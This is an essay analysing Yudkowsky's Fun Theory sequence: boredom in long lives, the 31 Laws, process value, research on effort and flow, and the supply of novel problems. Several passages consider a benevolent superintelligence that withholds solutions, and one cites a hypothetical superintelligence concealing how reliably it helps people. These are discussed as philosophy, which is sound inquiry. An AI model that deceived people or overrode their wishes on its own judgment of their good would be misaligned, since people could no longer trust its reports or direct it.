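# Fun theory's conditions for a worthwhile life, and whether they require a superintelligence to leave problems unsolved

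## What fun theory is and what it says about superintelligence

Fun theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what would make life worth living in a world where technology meets every need and people have more power than they need. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it as a series of blog posts in December 2008 and January 2009. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 of them. The posts often discuss computer games, because games clearly show people choosing to put effort into something they don't have to do.

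Fun theory tries to explain what goes wrong in a future like the one Yudkowsky describes in *High Challenge*, a post of 19 December 2008. Machines do every job, including the intellectual ones, and people own the machines and live on the proceeds. A stock answer to how people would fill their time is that they would play computer games, much better ones than ours. But games take effort, so somebody writes a program that takes over whenever the player gets stuck or bored. Now one programmer is making the game harder while another makes it easier, and it would be simpler to build an easy game in the first place. If the point of playing were to collect gold and experience points, each of these steps would be an improvement, yet the last one leaves a person looking forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

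People still describe the puzzle in similar terms. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes fits of dread at the thought that automation will bring an irreparable loss of value to human life. He quotes a reassurance from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life without hunting would be meaningless, yet we who no longer hunt don't find it so. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a meaningful life depends on one particular kind of work. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky's puzzle, because the people who gave up hunting found other things that needed doing, and in the puzzle machines do those as well.

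### The posts and their targets

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether anyone would ever run out of fun. He answered that a mind can keep enjoying itself as long as it cares about solving problems that are new to it, and that the supply of such problems seems to grow faster than the intelligence needed to understand them. He aimed only to show one inexhaustible kind of fun, and left open whether there were others. Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy (2016) later brought the idea into academic writing. They borrowed the term "fun space" for the range of activities that would not bore a mind, and discussed how much of it different kinds of minds could reach.

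The 2002 essay opens with questions that are mostly about the supply of fun, such as how much the universe holds. One of them, whether a much-enhanced human would need artificial danger, is close to the question of what a powerful helper should hold back, but that question isn't on the list. Yudkowsky raised it in *Beyond the Reach of God*, a 2008 post that predates the series, where he allows that a benevolent superintelligence might be right to refuse a request for a banana. Parents don't give children everything they ask for either, and he mentions "fun-theoretic arguments" against granting every wish at once.

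A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at every intellectual task. It shows restraint when it chooses not to do something for people that it could do. The banana example is interesting only if the AI is benevolent, since an AI that cared nothing for people would need no special reason to refuse them a banana. Fun theory doesn't solve the separate and much larger problem of how to build a benevolent superintelligence.

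The series first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The two were also debating there that season how quickly an AI could improve itself, an exchange later published as a book. So regular readers already knew the idea of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky takes its possibility for granted in the fun theory posts. Many readers also knew the transhumanist case for using technology to lengthen lives and enhance minds, and the standard objection that people who lived for thousands of years would be bored.

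Fun theory's first target was the complaint that an endless life would be boring. In a statement of aims quoted on LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page, Yudkowsky objects that conservatives treat this as a decisive argument against longer lifespans and against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). He also worries that if nobody can picture a future they would want to live in, few will work to bring one about. *Fun Theory* distinguishes two forms of the boredom objection: enhanced minds might outgrow every challenge, or superhuman machines might look after every need and leave people no challenges. An endless supply of new problems would answer the first form but wouldn't obviously answer the second, because a machine that solved each problem before people got to it could leave them idle however many there were.

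Yudkowsky also criticized religion. One traditional explanation for why a good God permits so much suffering is that hardship makes people free and responsible. He replied that a benevolent designer could have made a far better world than ours even by those standards. He also criticized religious descriptions of heaven, borrowing George Orwell's complaint that Christian writers could offer only gold, precious stones and endless hymns.

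Yudkowsky's criticism is slightly misdirected because it targets a popular picture of heaven. Under *31 Laws of Fun*, his closing summary of the series (26 January 2009), a commenter who had spent two years at Bible college pointed out that the hymn-singing in the Book of Revelation happens during the apocalypse, and that the final chapters, which describe heaven, don't mention it. Christian philosophers also disagree about whether heaven is static. Hill (2018), in *In Defence of Inactivity*, reports that "dynamic" views, in which the blessed go on developing forever, are currently popular, partly because they seem to deal with boredom. Hill himself defends a static view and thinks it deals with boredom better. The picture Yudkowsky attacks is common enough to be worth attacking, but whether eternal rest would be dull is still in dispute.

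Fun theory also draws on science fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character rewrites his own mind so that carving table legs stays absorbing for centuries. He avoids boredom by lowering his standard for what is interesting. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machines run a rich civilisation, and Yudkowsky complains that they overshadow the humans who live in it. But boredom may not be people's main objection to utopias. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, a later Cold Takes essay, mentions people who associated the very idea of utopia with totalitarianism. They were presumably worried about who would be in charge, and making life more interesting would not have addressed that.

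### An ordinary day

*Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, which Yudkowsky published on 17 December 2008, gives one explanation of why imagined utopias so regularly go wrong. According to a community summary, *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, people picture the moment of hearing the good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") when they should picture a typical moment ten years later. They also assume they would enjoy things that they only think they should enjoy. The *31 Laws* opens with the same advice, noting that streets of gold and no more work sound wonderful to an exhausted peasant but might not be much fun two months later. The test for any proposed utopia is therefore to imagine an ordinary day for someone who has had time to get used to it.

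A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, supports this from outside the series. It uses the term "hedonic normalization" for the way people stop being thrilled by what is normal to them. People who live among the technologies of *Star Trek* wouldn't be thrilled by them, but we assume they would be because we imagine how we would feel if we woke up there.

But the post applies the same reasoning to the past. We would be miserable if a time machine stranded us in the thirteenth century, so we wrongly infer that people who lived then were miserable. If people get used to hardship, they can presumably get used to idleness too, and someone living in the dullest utopia might sincerely report that today was a good day. So asking how people would feel on an ordinary day doesn't clearly favour Yudkowsky's side.

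An ordinary day in utopia works better as a test of eudaimonia than of mood. Eudaimonia, a Greek word central to Aristotle's ethics, means a life that goes well as a whole, as opposed to one that merely feels pleasant. The extreme example of a merely pleasant life is "wireheading", stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly and forever. A wirehead feels wonderful but does nothing, knows nobody and learns nothing. The LessWrong contributors name love, learning, challenge and aesthetic experience among the things a fulfilled human life needs besides pleasure, and they warn against maximising any one of them at the expense of the rest. The day passes if, looking at all of it, you would want it to be your life. That is harder to measure than mood, and people can disagree about what belongs on the list. Yudkowsky relies a good deal on readers sharing his reactions.

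### The 31 laws

The *31 Laws* omits most of the argument and keeps the advice, which Yudkowsky addresses to the "would-be author or futurist" who wants to imagine a world worth living in. The first law is the ordinary-day test, and the second warns against filling utopia with worthy activities that nobody enjoys. Laws 3 to 12 are mostly about the shape of a single life, which should offer challenge and novelty, keep getting better in partly surprising ways, and add up to a story with lasting consequences. The next eight deal with outside pressures: gods who choreograph people's lives, competition with six billion rivals, politics on a scale that nobody can influence, and temptations that allow no lapse of willpower. The laws after that cover other people, the risks of tampering with minds, and pain, which in a better world would at least be in proportion to the mistake. Most of the remaining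 laws are about imagination. Yudkowsky argues that a really good future should unsettle us, just as parts of our world would horrify Benjamin Franklin. The last two laws are about what people might care about once hardly anyone needs rescuing.

Four ingredients in this list bear most directly on what a superintelligence should do for people. The first is high challenge (law 3), for which Yudkowsky recommends clearing away drudgery to make room for better work. The second is complex novelty (laws 4 and 5), which means that life should keep teaching people new things and that they should grow smarter at a pace they can absorb. The third is a world that fully engages the senses and the body (law 6). The fourth is living by one's own strength (laws 10 and 11), which means doing things for oneself and becoming more formidable over time. Yudkowsky had already published a post on each ingredient,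 one a day from 19 to 22 December.

Several other laws deal directly with restraint. In law 13, Yudkowsky suggests that a good world might run on stable rules that are the same for everyone, and that the benefit would come from choosing those rules wisely at the start, without steering individual lives afterwards. He warns in law 17 that extra options can do harm, and in law 20 that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out "is not always helping them". He comes closest to recommending that a problem stay unsolved in law 22, which is about the mismatch between what men and women want in each other. He would rather nudge the situation until people can solve it themselves than wave a magic wand, and he calls it a general principle that things should be neither wholly easy nor pointlessly frustrating.

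These remarks are hedged, and some are about storytelling, most clearly law 14, on vastly superior beings. Yudkowsky gives two remedies: alter people's emotions so that they no longer mind being unnecessary, or keep the superior beings well out of human affairs. A novelist can use only the second, because novelists can't alter their readers' emotions. A real civilisation might be able to use both, although in law 23 Yudkowsky calls tampering with emotions far more fraught than changing the environment. He also says that powerful AIs in real life could probably be neither sentient nor meddlesome. The fact that a story needs its hero to matter to the plot doesn't imply that a life needs the same.

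He also accepts that some problems will disappear. He acknowledges in law 30 that a true utopia will run short of victims to rescue, and he never proposes in the list that some people be left in danger so that others can rescue them.

### Two claims about restraint

Fun theory can be read as making either of two claims, which are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that a benevolent superintelligence must leave some problems unsolved even though it could solve them. The weak claim is that humans must keep some worthwhile activity, no matter which problems the superintelligence has solved.

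Suppose two parents each have a child who loves crosswords, and each parent could finish today's puzzle in ten minutes. The first leaves it blank. The second solves it on a separate sheet, hides the sheet and says nothing. Both children get the same empty grid and the same happy hour. If the strong claim held for crosswords, the second parent would have done wrong just by solving the puzzle. On the weak claim, both parents have done enough. Both also showed restraint, the first by not solving the puzzle and the second by not sharing the answers. But a parent could satisfy the weak claim without any restraint, by reading out the answers over breakfast and then taking the child swimming.

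The parent with the drawer is compatible with Law 20, which is about telling people things and doesn't require that nobody find them out. Law 17 is harder to reconcile with the drawer. Yudkowsky holds that being offered a way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who always refuses the offer. A shut drawer isn't quite an offer, but a child who knows about it could ask for it to be opened. This hardly matters with newspaper crosswords, since solvers don't mind that the setter already knows the answers. But a mathematician who had spent ten years on a conjecture might mind a great deal on learning that a machine had proved it in the first week and tactfully kept quiet.

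## High challenge: valuing the effort as well as the result

Each step from automated work to a screen reading "YOU WIN" follows the same rule of keeping the reward and cutting the effort. Anyone who dislikes the final step has to reject the rule or say where it stops applying.

Real players are happy to automate parts of a game, but they find the idea of automating all of it funny. One reader commenting on *High Challenge* pointed out that people who played World of Warcraft, a popular online role-playing game, already used programs to look up items and spells and to track prices at the auction house. Another reader linked to Progress Quest, a joke game that plays itself while its owner watches the numbers rise.

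Instead of "getting rid of work", Yudkowsky suggests talking about removing low-quality work to make room for high-quality work. He describes computer games as "synthetic work" that is less stressful and more engaging than many jobs, but also artificial and isolating. He therefore finds them an odd replacement for everything people used to do, and thinks it would be better to give people good work.

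He doesn't say what makes work high-quality. One reader defined work as anything you would rather have someone else do, such as cleaning the toilet, and by that definition there is no high-quality work to make room for. But the definition suggests a usable test, which is whether you would still want to do a task yourself if you could have the result without doing it. Most people would let someone else clean the toilet, but few keen runners would let someone else run their race, even if they could keep the medal.

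### Histories and end states

Yudkowsky describes the difference between the toilet and the race in terms of "3D" and "4D" states. A 3D state is the world at one moment, and a 4D state is the world over a stretch of time. Write a history as a sequence of momentary states:

h = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ)

Someone who cares only about how things end up values a history h by its last state, so U(h) = u(sₙ). Someone who also cares how things got there values the whole sequence of states, so U(h) = v(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ). Process value is value that depends on how a result comes about. Formally, a person's values include it if v ranks some history above another that ends in the same state.

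Yudkowsky wants 4D values because 3D goals run out once the universe has the property you were after. He accepts that such goals can matter enormously (curing cancer is his example), but he thinks a long-run meaning of life should consist of things that are good to pursue, not only good to have.

This conflates whether a goal is 3D or 4D with whether it runs out. Some 4D goals also run out, since having climbed Everest is a fact about your history that takes only one climb to achieve. Some 3D goals, such as keeping a garden free of weeds, never do. The formal definition is also too broad. The total pleasantness of all moments, v = p(s₀) + p(s₁) + … + p(sₙ), is a function of the whole history, and a wirehead scores very well on it. To capture the value of a challenge, v has to depend on the connections between moments, and in particular on whether the win came from the training.

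One reader doubted that the difference between 3D (the end state) and 4D (the whole history) meant anything, because brains store memories physically and the end state therefore already contains a record of the path. The reader couldn't think of an end state that was worth less than the whole history that led to it.

Suppose a woman trains for a year and wins a race. In another history, she spends that year unconscious. Then a machine builds up her legs and lungs, gives her memories of training and winning, hangs a medal on her wall, and gives everyone else matching memories. The two histories end in the same state, so a utility function u that depends only on the end state assigns them the same value. If you think the first history was better, you care about something besides the end state.

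The reader could answer that the memories in the second history are false, and that false memories are worth less. But that concedes the point, because her brain is the same in both histories and only the events of the year before make the memories false. No function of the last moment alone can distinguish true memories from false ones. The reader could also accept that the two histories are equally good. That is consistent, but it implies that a superintelligence could give everyone a magnificent past overnight and nobody would have missed anything.

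The reader is right in a technical sense. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the exact state of the universe fixes its entire past, so two different histories can never end in exactly the same state. A year of training would leave traces somewhere, perhaps in slightly warmer air. But those traces are not why anyone prefers the real training. The example works just as well if the end states match in everything that anyone remembers or could ever find out.

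The case needs one more adjustment. The unconscious woman misses a year of experience, and that alone could explain why her history seems worse, whatever we think about effort. Suppose instead that the machine gives her the year as a vivid dream, with all the same aches and cheers. (This is close to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which offers a lifetime of simulated experience.) The two histories now also contain the same sum of pleasant moments, so anyone who still prefers the real year must care about what actually happened.

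In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky says it can matter to you whether the person you love is a real human being or a convincing chatbot that feels nothing, even if you would never know the difference. In *Free to Optimize*, another post in the series, he considers a superintelligence that hides how reliably it will help people. He grants that the deception might work, but replies that we are allowed to have preferences about the world outside our heads.

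### The footrace

Yudkowsky wants a challenge to supply "the true effort, the true victory, and the true experience", and he illustrates all three with a footrace. True effort means running on your own skill and willpower, which rules out pressing a button marked "Win". True victory means that the other racers are real and that you have a real chance of winning or losing. He thinks the victory is genuine even if physics settled the result long ago, as long as no outside agent picked you as the winner. True experience means that someone feels what it is like to run the race. A program with no feelings would be no substitute, even if it went through the motions trillions of times a second.

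Yudkowsky's demand for true effort led to an argument with readers. He had remarked that nobody designs their own leg muscles, so a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between the people who built them. Readers replied that nobody designs their own brain either. Yudkowsky answered that he had said "purer", not "pure", and that someone who rewrote their own mind would depend less on circuits they don't understand. One reader had already objected that if all the contestants keep redesigning their minds, they may end up identical, which would leave little to compete over. The footrace example doesn't depend on settling this argument, because a runner with inherited legs still has to train them.

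Another reader wondered why the destination should matter at all, since people could leave any really important goal to their "AI buddies" and enjoy the journey. That seems right for some activities, such as jogging, which doesn't need a finishing line. It is harder to separate the enjoyment of a race from its result, because runners enjoy trying to win, and they can't do that if nobody minds who comes first.

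Yudkowsky's reason for doing things, rather than lying back and enjoying himself, is that he doesn't want to become a more passive sort of thing, a "happy blob". Natural selection built minds to solve problems, but he doesn't think that human nature justifies anything by itself. His preference is a good reason for him, but not for someone who would quite like to be a happy blob, so it matters how widely people share it and what exactly they prefer.

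### Whether people like effort

Psychologists have mostly studied how effort feels and when people choose it, rather than whether it makes a life go better. These questions differ, since a hard year can be miserable and still worth it. But if people simply disliked trying hard, that would count against a theory of fun.

There is a good deal of evidence that people find mental effort unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks, from categorising short sounds to operating on real patients. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire on which people rate, among other things, how hard they had to work on a task and how discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt. For every extra point of effort on a 100-point scale, the average frustration rating for a task was 0.85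 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). This held for varied and repetitive tasks, and for people with and without training in the task. Of 15 factors that might have affected the relationship, only the continent made a significant difference, with effort somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia.

The average frustration rating was only 34.6, so most participants weren't severely frustrated. David and colleagues compared group averages, which can't show that any one person gets more frustrated by trying harder. Feeling frustrated could also lead people to conclude that the task was hard work.

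David and colleagues suggest that millions of people enjoy chess even though thinking is unpleasant, because winning games and feeling competent more than make up for the effort. A reader of *High Challenge* who had spent over 1,000 hours in World of Warcraft explained that game's appeal in a similar way, saying that the goals were clear, progress never reversed, and the steady trickle of gold and points seemed a little like wireheading.

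This explanation is a problem for Yudkowsky. If the effort in chess is only a drawback, a game that gave the same sense of mastery without it would be better, and the argument leads back towards "YOU WIN". His best reply is probably that no such game is possible, because it is hard to feel that you have mastered something easy. Effort would then be necessary for a sense of mastery, which is enough to keep challenge in utopia but is a weaker claim than saying that effort is good in itself.

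People's choices don't support his view much either. In the two experiments in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants could often choose between an easy task and a harder one, and they strongly preferred the easy one. Some occasionally took the harder task, especially when the reward went up. This suggests that few people seek out challenge for its own sake.

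The results are better for challenges that people can meet. Flow is complete absorption in what one is doing. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi developed the idea partly by studying rock climbers and chess players. The standard theory is that flow comes from a balance between high challenge and high skill. Fong, Zaleski and Leach, in *The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow* (2014), pooled 28 studies and found that this balance was moderately related to flow. It was more weakly related to intrinsic motivation, or wanting to do something for its own sake.

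They also found that the balance mattered less in work and education, and in studies that used experience sampling, a method in which researchers contact people during the day and ask what they are doing and how it feels. The experience-sampling result is disappointing for fun theory, because that method is psychology's closest equivalent to Yudkowsky's question about an ordinary day.

Some flow researchers come close to assuming their conclusion, because they define flow as a balance of challenge and skill. Engeser and Rheinberg (2008), in *Flow, performance and moderators of challenge-skill balance*, measured the components of the experience separately, and their three studies only partly supported the theory. How much the balance mattered depended on how important people thought the activity was. However, *Does skills-demands compatibility result in intrinsic motivation?* reports two experiments,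 one with a computer game and one with a knowledge task, and the results favour the view that matching difficulty to skill helps to cause flow.

A more recent theory may explain why. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose that flow depends on the mutual information between the end a person wants, E, and the means of getting it, M. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another:

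I(M;E) = H(E) − H(E|M)

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the result, and H(E|M) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the means. A button that always wins scores zero because the result was never in doubt. A lottery also scores zero because nothing you do affects the result. If you win exactly when you run well, and you run well half the time, the score is one bit, the maximum for a win-or-lose contest. If you run well 95% of the time, or only 5%, the score falls to about 0.29 bits.

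In five experiments using several activities, Melnikoff and colleagues found that raising the mutual information increased both flow and enjoyment. Their theory also fits an earlier finding, cited in *Inverted U-Shaped Curvilinear Relationship between Challenge and One's Intrinsic Motivation*, that people enjoy a close game more than one they win by a wide margin. One of Yudkowsky's commenters goes further, saying that a game isn't much fun for them unless they fail repeatedly "until I get good".

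This gives Yudkowsky a decent explanation of what is wrong with the "Win" button, but it doesn't support his demand that the victory be real. How absorbed a runner feels presumably depends on what the runner believes about the race, so a race fixed without the runner's knowledge would feel exactly like a fair one. Experiments on flow therefore can't show that anything is wrong with fixing it.

Success also seems to matter when people look back on their efforts. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, reviewed evidence that effort adds value as well as costing something. They didn't calculate an overall effect size, but they did set out a model of how people might decide how hard to try:

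expected value of effort = Σ Pr(outcome | effort) × Value(outcome) + Reward(effort) − Cost(effort)

The sum is over the possible outcomes. Effort might be rewarding in itself, which would increase Reward(effort) whether or not the person succeeded. Or it might make the outcome matter more, adding w × effort × Value(outcome) to Value(outcome), where w is the weight this person gives to effort. In that case, working harder would make success feel better and failure feel worse.

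Inzlicht and colleagues found more evidence that effort raises the value of its results than that people value effort itself. People will pay more for furniture they have successfully assembled than for identical ready-made furniture, and rats seem to like food better after working hard for it. As evidence that people value effort itself, mountaineers say they value their sport because it is so demanding, though Inzlicht and colleagues call this anecdotal. Some people also seem to seek out hard thinking and enjoy it.

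Effort may not make people value a result more if somebody else benefits from it. In a study reported in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, participants who worked for another person's reward showed no sign of valuing it more afterwards. Before, during and after the work, they valued the reward less because of the effort involved.

In a Radboud University news item, Bijleveld says that generative AI can spare people a lot of annoying brainwork but that the results will feel less rewarding. The furniture findings make this plausible, although his own meta-analysis didn't measure how people felt about their results.

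Nobody has to do anything in Yudkowsky's future, so the most relevant challenges for fun theory are those that people choose. There is less direct evidence on these. Pursuit of Happiness, a website about the science of happiness, summarises two studies that Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi published in 2012. In one, enjoyment correlated strongly with how challenging people found the activity (r = .68). The other compared 1,145 observations of people pursuing a goal for its own sake with 1,860 observations of people pursuing goals for other reasons, as in tests and assignments. People enjoyed challenge more when doing the activity for its own sake.

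David and colleagues found that effort was no less unpleasant when people had control over a task. This does not contradict the point above, because by control they meant room to make decisions within the task, such as picking a route in a driving simulator. People who can choose their route may still not want to be in the simulator.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) raise a similar objection in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* They say it is unclear whether the meta-analysis covered any thinking that people had started on their own initiative. For that kind of thinking, theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with less unpleasant feeling. They also argue that the questionnaire item on effort measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people are thinking.

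David and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argued that if intrinsic motivation made effort pleasant, effort should have felt better in tasks with feedback, company or room for decisions, and it didn't. This is a reasonable indirect test, but it doesn't replace studying people who work on a chess problem because they feel like it.

Comparing activities done for their own sake with tests or assignments may not show whether choosing a challenge makes it more enjoyable, because people tend to take up hobbies whose difficulties they like. Researchers could test this by letting some people pick a challenge, assigning the same challenge to others who like it equally well, and comparing how much each group enjoys it.

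*The Effort Paradox* reports that people give more to a cancer charity when the fundraising event is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. But they are less willing to take part in a strenuous fundraiser when there is an obvious effortless way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues conclude that effort feels meaningless when there is an obvious easy alternative. This is worrying for anyone who expects to live alongside a superintelligence, which would provide such an alternative to nearly everything. Yet people who run for pleasure don't seem to mind that cars exist, because they aren't running to get to the end of the route. The fundraisers, by contrast, wanted the money, which the easy method would also have raised.

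## Complex novelty: whether there is always something left to learn

Someone could run the same race every morning for ten thousand years, with real effort against real rivals, and meet every condition Yudkowsky sets for a challenge, but it would get very dull. In *Complex Novelty*, which he posted the day after *High Challenge*, he asks whether people who lived that long would always have something new to do.

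Yudkowsky's example of how things could go wrong is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* who makes table legs. Peer has finished 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He had earlier proved new results in group theory (the mathematics of symmetry), written more than three hundred comic operas, and studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, until he felt he understood consciousness. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He could imagine carving one table leg if he learned something from it that wasn't obvious, but Peer can't learn anything from his latest leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones.

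He takes it to imply that Peer has used up everything better. One reader disagreed, and the novel seems to support that reader. A program called an exoself gives Peer a new vocation at random intervals, so it was only by chance that he moved from consciousness to table legs, and he may still be able to write many more operas. In that case, Peer's problem is that he doesn't care whether he learns anything, and having more to learn wouldn't help him.

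### What learning uses up

Yudkowsky uses the term "Fun Space" for the set of problems that a given mind would find worth doing. He places these problems in the "borderland between triviality and impossibility". Noughts and crosses is too easy for an adult, and some problems are so hard that you can't learn much even by failing at them.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it can learn several deep ideas from solving the first scrambled cube. One is that a sequence of moves can work as a tool, shifting a few pieces and leaving the rest where they were. Another is parity. Every turn of a face amounts to an even number of swaps, so no sequence of turns can swap just two pieces. The second cube may still be hard enough to enjoy, but the solver already knows those ideas. He doubts that he would learn anything as fundamental even from a four-dimensional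 cube. We should therefore measure Fun Space by counting lessons instead of puzzles, because learning one lesson can leave nothing new to learn from a great many puzzles.

Learning makes some problems too easy to be interesting, but it also brings others within reach. Clever people learn faster, so they might seem likely to run out of problems sooner, and chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer should therefore make himself stupid enough to find each table leg a new challenge. But a chimpanzee can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all, and it is easier to invent group theory if you have already solved the cube.

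Yudkowsky thinks that a larger or better-designed brain has the same effect on a bigger scale, because some insights require a brain of a certain size. He notes that Egan seems to believe the opposite, that humans can understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, making people smarter would mostly get them through the same Fun Space faster.

### A toy calculation

A brain of size N can represent about 2^N problems. Yudkowsky suggests that even if the number worth doing grew only as N², there would still be "way more fun than you can handle". Some invented numbers show what he means. Suppose that a mind of size N has N² lessons available and learns ten of them a day:

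years of novelty = N² / (10 × 365.25)

Doubling N from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the number of lessons from one million to four million, and the time they last from about 274 years to about 1,095 years.

This leaves out Yudkowsky's own point that smarter minds learn faster. In the table, both minds follow the same rule for learning speed, set so that the smaller one learns ten lessons a day.

| Lessons learned per day | Novelty lasts, N = 1,000 | Novelty lasts, N = 2,000 |
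|---|---|---|
| Ten, whatever the size of the mind | 274 years | 1,095 years |
| In proportion to N | 274 years | 548 years |
| In proportion to N² | 274 years | 274 years |
| In proportion to N³ | 274 years | 137 years |

So growing smarter extends the supply only if Fun Space grows faster than the speed at which the mind gets through it. On the growth of Fun Space, Yudkowsky points out in *Continuous Improvement*, a later post in the series, that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans can have much more than four times as much fun. He doesn't compare that increase with how much faster humans learn.

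Nobody has proved that Fun Space is infinite. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, define fun as a function that takes a mind and a piece of information and returns true or false. Fun Space is infinite if the function returns true infinitely often, which they admit they can't prove. A reader of *Complex Novelty* offered a quick proof for a mind with infinite computing resources: spend a year contemplating the number 1, then a year contemplating the number 2, and so on. The reader rightly called this example degenerate, but it shows that an infinite supply of new things to do isn't worth much unless they are worth doing.

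### How fast people should get smarter

Yudkowsky suggests, without giving a number, that people should get smarter at least fast enough to make sense of what they have learned, so that their minds don't fill up with disconnected memories. The *31 Laws* sets the maximum at the pace they can absorb. He expects some sadness in having to move on after exploring only a tiny part of Fun Space at each level, and he compares it to leaving a computer game with most of the monsters still alive.

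In the toy model, a mind that learns ten lessons a day uses up about 3,650 a year. Growth of 0.18% a year is enough to replace them at N = 1,000, and about 0.05% is enough at N = 2,000.

In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky considers the much more demanding case of people who want every year to be better than the last by a fixed percentage. If the value of a life grows as the cube of brain size and people insist on 2% more value each year, their brains have to grow tenfold about every 350 years. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so they would run out of material after some 28,000 years. If value grew only as the square of brain size, this would take about 18,600 years. Yudkowsky thinks people could last far longer, perhaps until the end of the universe, if their minds needed to grow by only a fixed amount each year.

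People who want something new to learn every day can therefore have it for a very long time with modest growth. They run out quickly only if they also want life to keep improving exponentially.

### Busy Beavers

There may be only a limited number of ideas as deep as parity. After learning those, people would use up the shallower ones, until they had only trivial facts left to discover, such as 845 × 109 = 92,105. Yudkowsky answers this worry with a problem from the theory of computation.

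A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer. It moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and it is always in one of n states, which determine what it does next. Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine starting on a tape of 0s takes before stopping. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

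No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, you could tell whether any machine ever stops by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all machines. Yudkowsky infers that each new record-holding machine seems to behave in some new and interesting way that no summary of the earlier ones would cover. A mind with infinite time could then keep having new insights forever. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

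The argument is weak where it moves from "no rule covers all of these" to "each of these is a deep insight". No rule generates a series of random coin tosses either. You learn something from each toss that you couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones, but it isn't a deep insight.

The evidence is better now than what Yudkowsky had in 2008, when people only believed that the fifth Busy Beaver value was 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that ran for that many steps in 1989, but nobody had ruled out a longer run. An online collaboration did so in 2024, using Coq, a program that checks proofs. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, explain that the proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Methods that can each settle a large family of machines at once handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of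 the 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it falls into a repeating loop.

Thirteen is about one machine in 14 million. This closely fits Yudkowsky's point about Rubik's Cube, since a few general lessons solved almost all the puzzles. But it also suggests that a new machine very rarely does anything new.

Six-state machines give him more support. Of the roughly 33 billion to consider, the collaboration had written individual proofs for about 2,000 by 2025 and had about 1,214 still undecided. Better general methods might deal with some of these, but adding one state had raised the number of machines that needed individual proofs or remained undecided from 13 to roughly 3,200. One of them, Antihydra, runs forever only if a certain simple sequence starting from 8 never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the Collatz conjecture,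 a notoriously hard problem about a similar sequence. Interesting machines therefore do seem to become more numerous as the number of states grows, although they remain rare.

Some Busy Beaver facts may be impossible to learn by proof. Mathematicians have built a 748-state machine that stops only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent, so those axioms can't be used to prove the Busy Beaver value for 748 states. Learning that value would require new axioms that people had some reason to trust.

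The argument also assumes infinite time. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky imagines a memory card that lists the first 10,000 record-holding machines, and he has some sympathy for a mathematician who would value it above the rest of the observable universe. But he doubts that anyone could extract the fun from the card without unlimited computing power. One reader thought the card was worth close to nothing, because using it to find out whether a machine stops could take about as long as running the record-holder. For people with finite lives, the toy calculation is more relevant than the Busy Beaver argument, even though its numbers are invented.

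### Whether puzzles are better than table legs

One reader of *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving "the n-th random irrelevant mathematical problem" is better than making the n-th table leg. Another asked what use it would be to know BB(254).

People seem willing to work on useless problems. The Busy Beaver collaboration was mostly people with no academic position, many of them software engineers or students. About 400 people wrote some 135,000 messages on its chat server. But they had chosen a famous problem that kept producing surprises. A random problem might teach its solver nothing, and by Yudkowsky's standard, solving it would then be no better than carving table legs.

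Other readers defended carving table legs, since the 89,402nd piece of wood might have something crawling in it that makes the carver rethink everything. One reader knew a mathematics professor who had made many archery bows and still enjoyed it. Yudkowsky can accept both examples, because wood varies and a good craftsman keeps learning from it. He objects to Peer because Peer would be just as happy if every leg were identical.

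But it is hard to say when two activities count as the same. Yudkowsky points out in *In Praise of Boredom* (18 January 2009) that nobody wants to be bored by breathing, although it is extremely repetitive, or by changing their beliefs in response to evidence. He concludes that we should look for novelty at a middle level, between basic processes such as breathing and very general ones such as thinking. Playing the same level of a video game forever is the wrong kind of repetition, and changing the pixels' colours slightly each time doesn't fix it.

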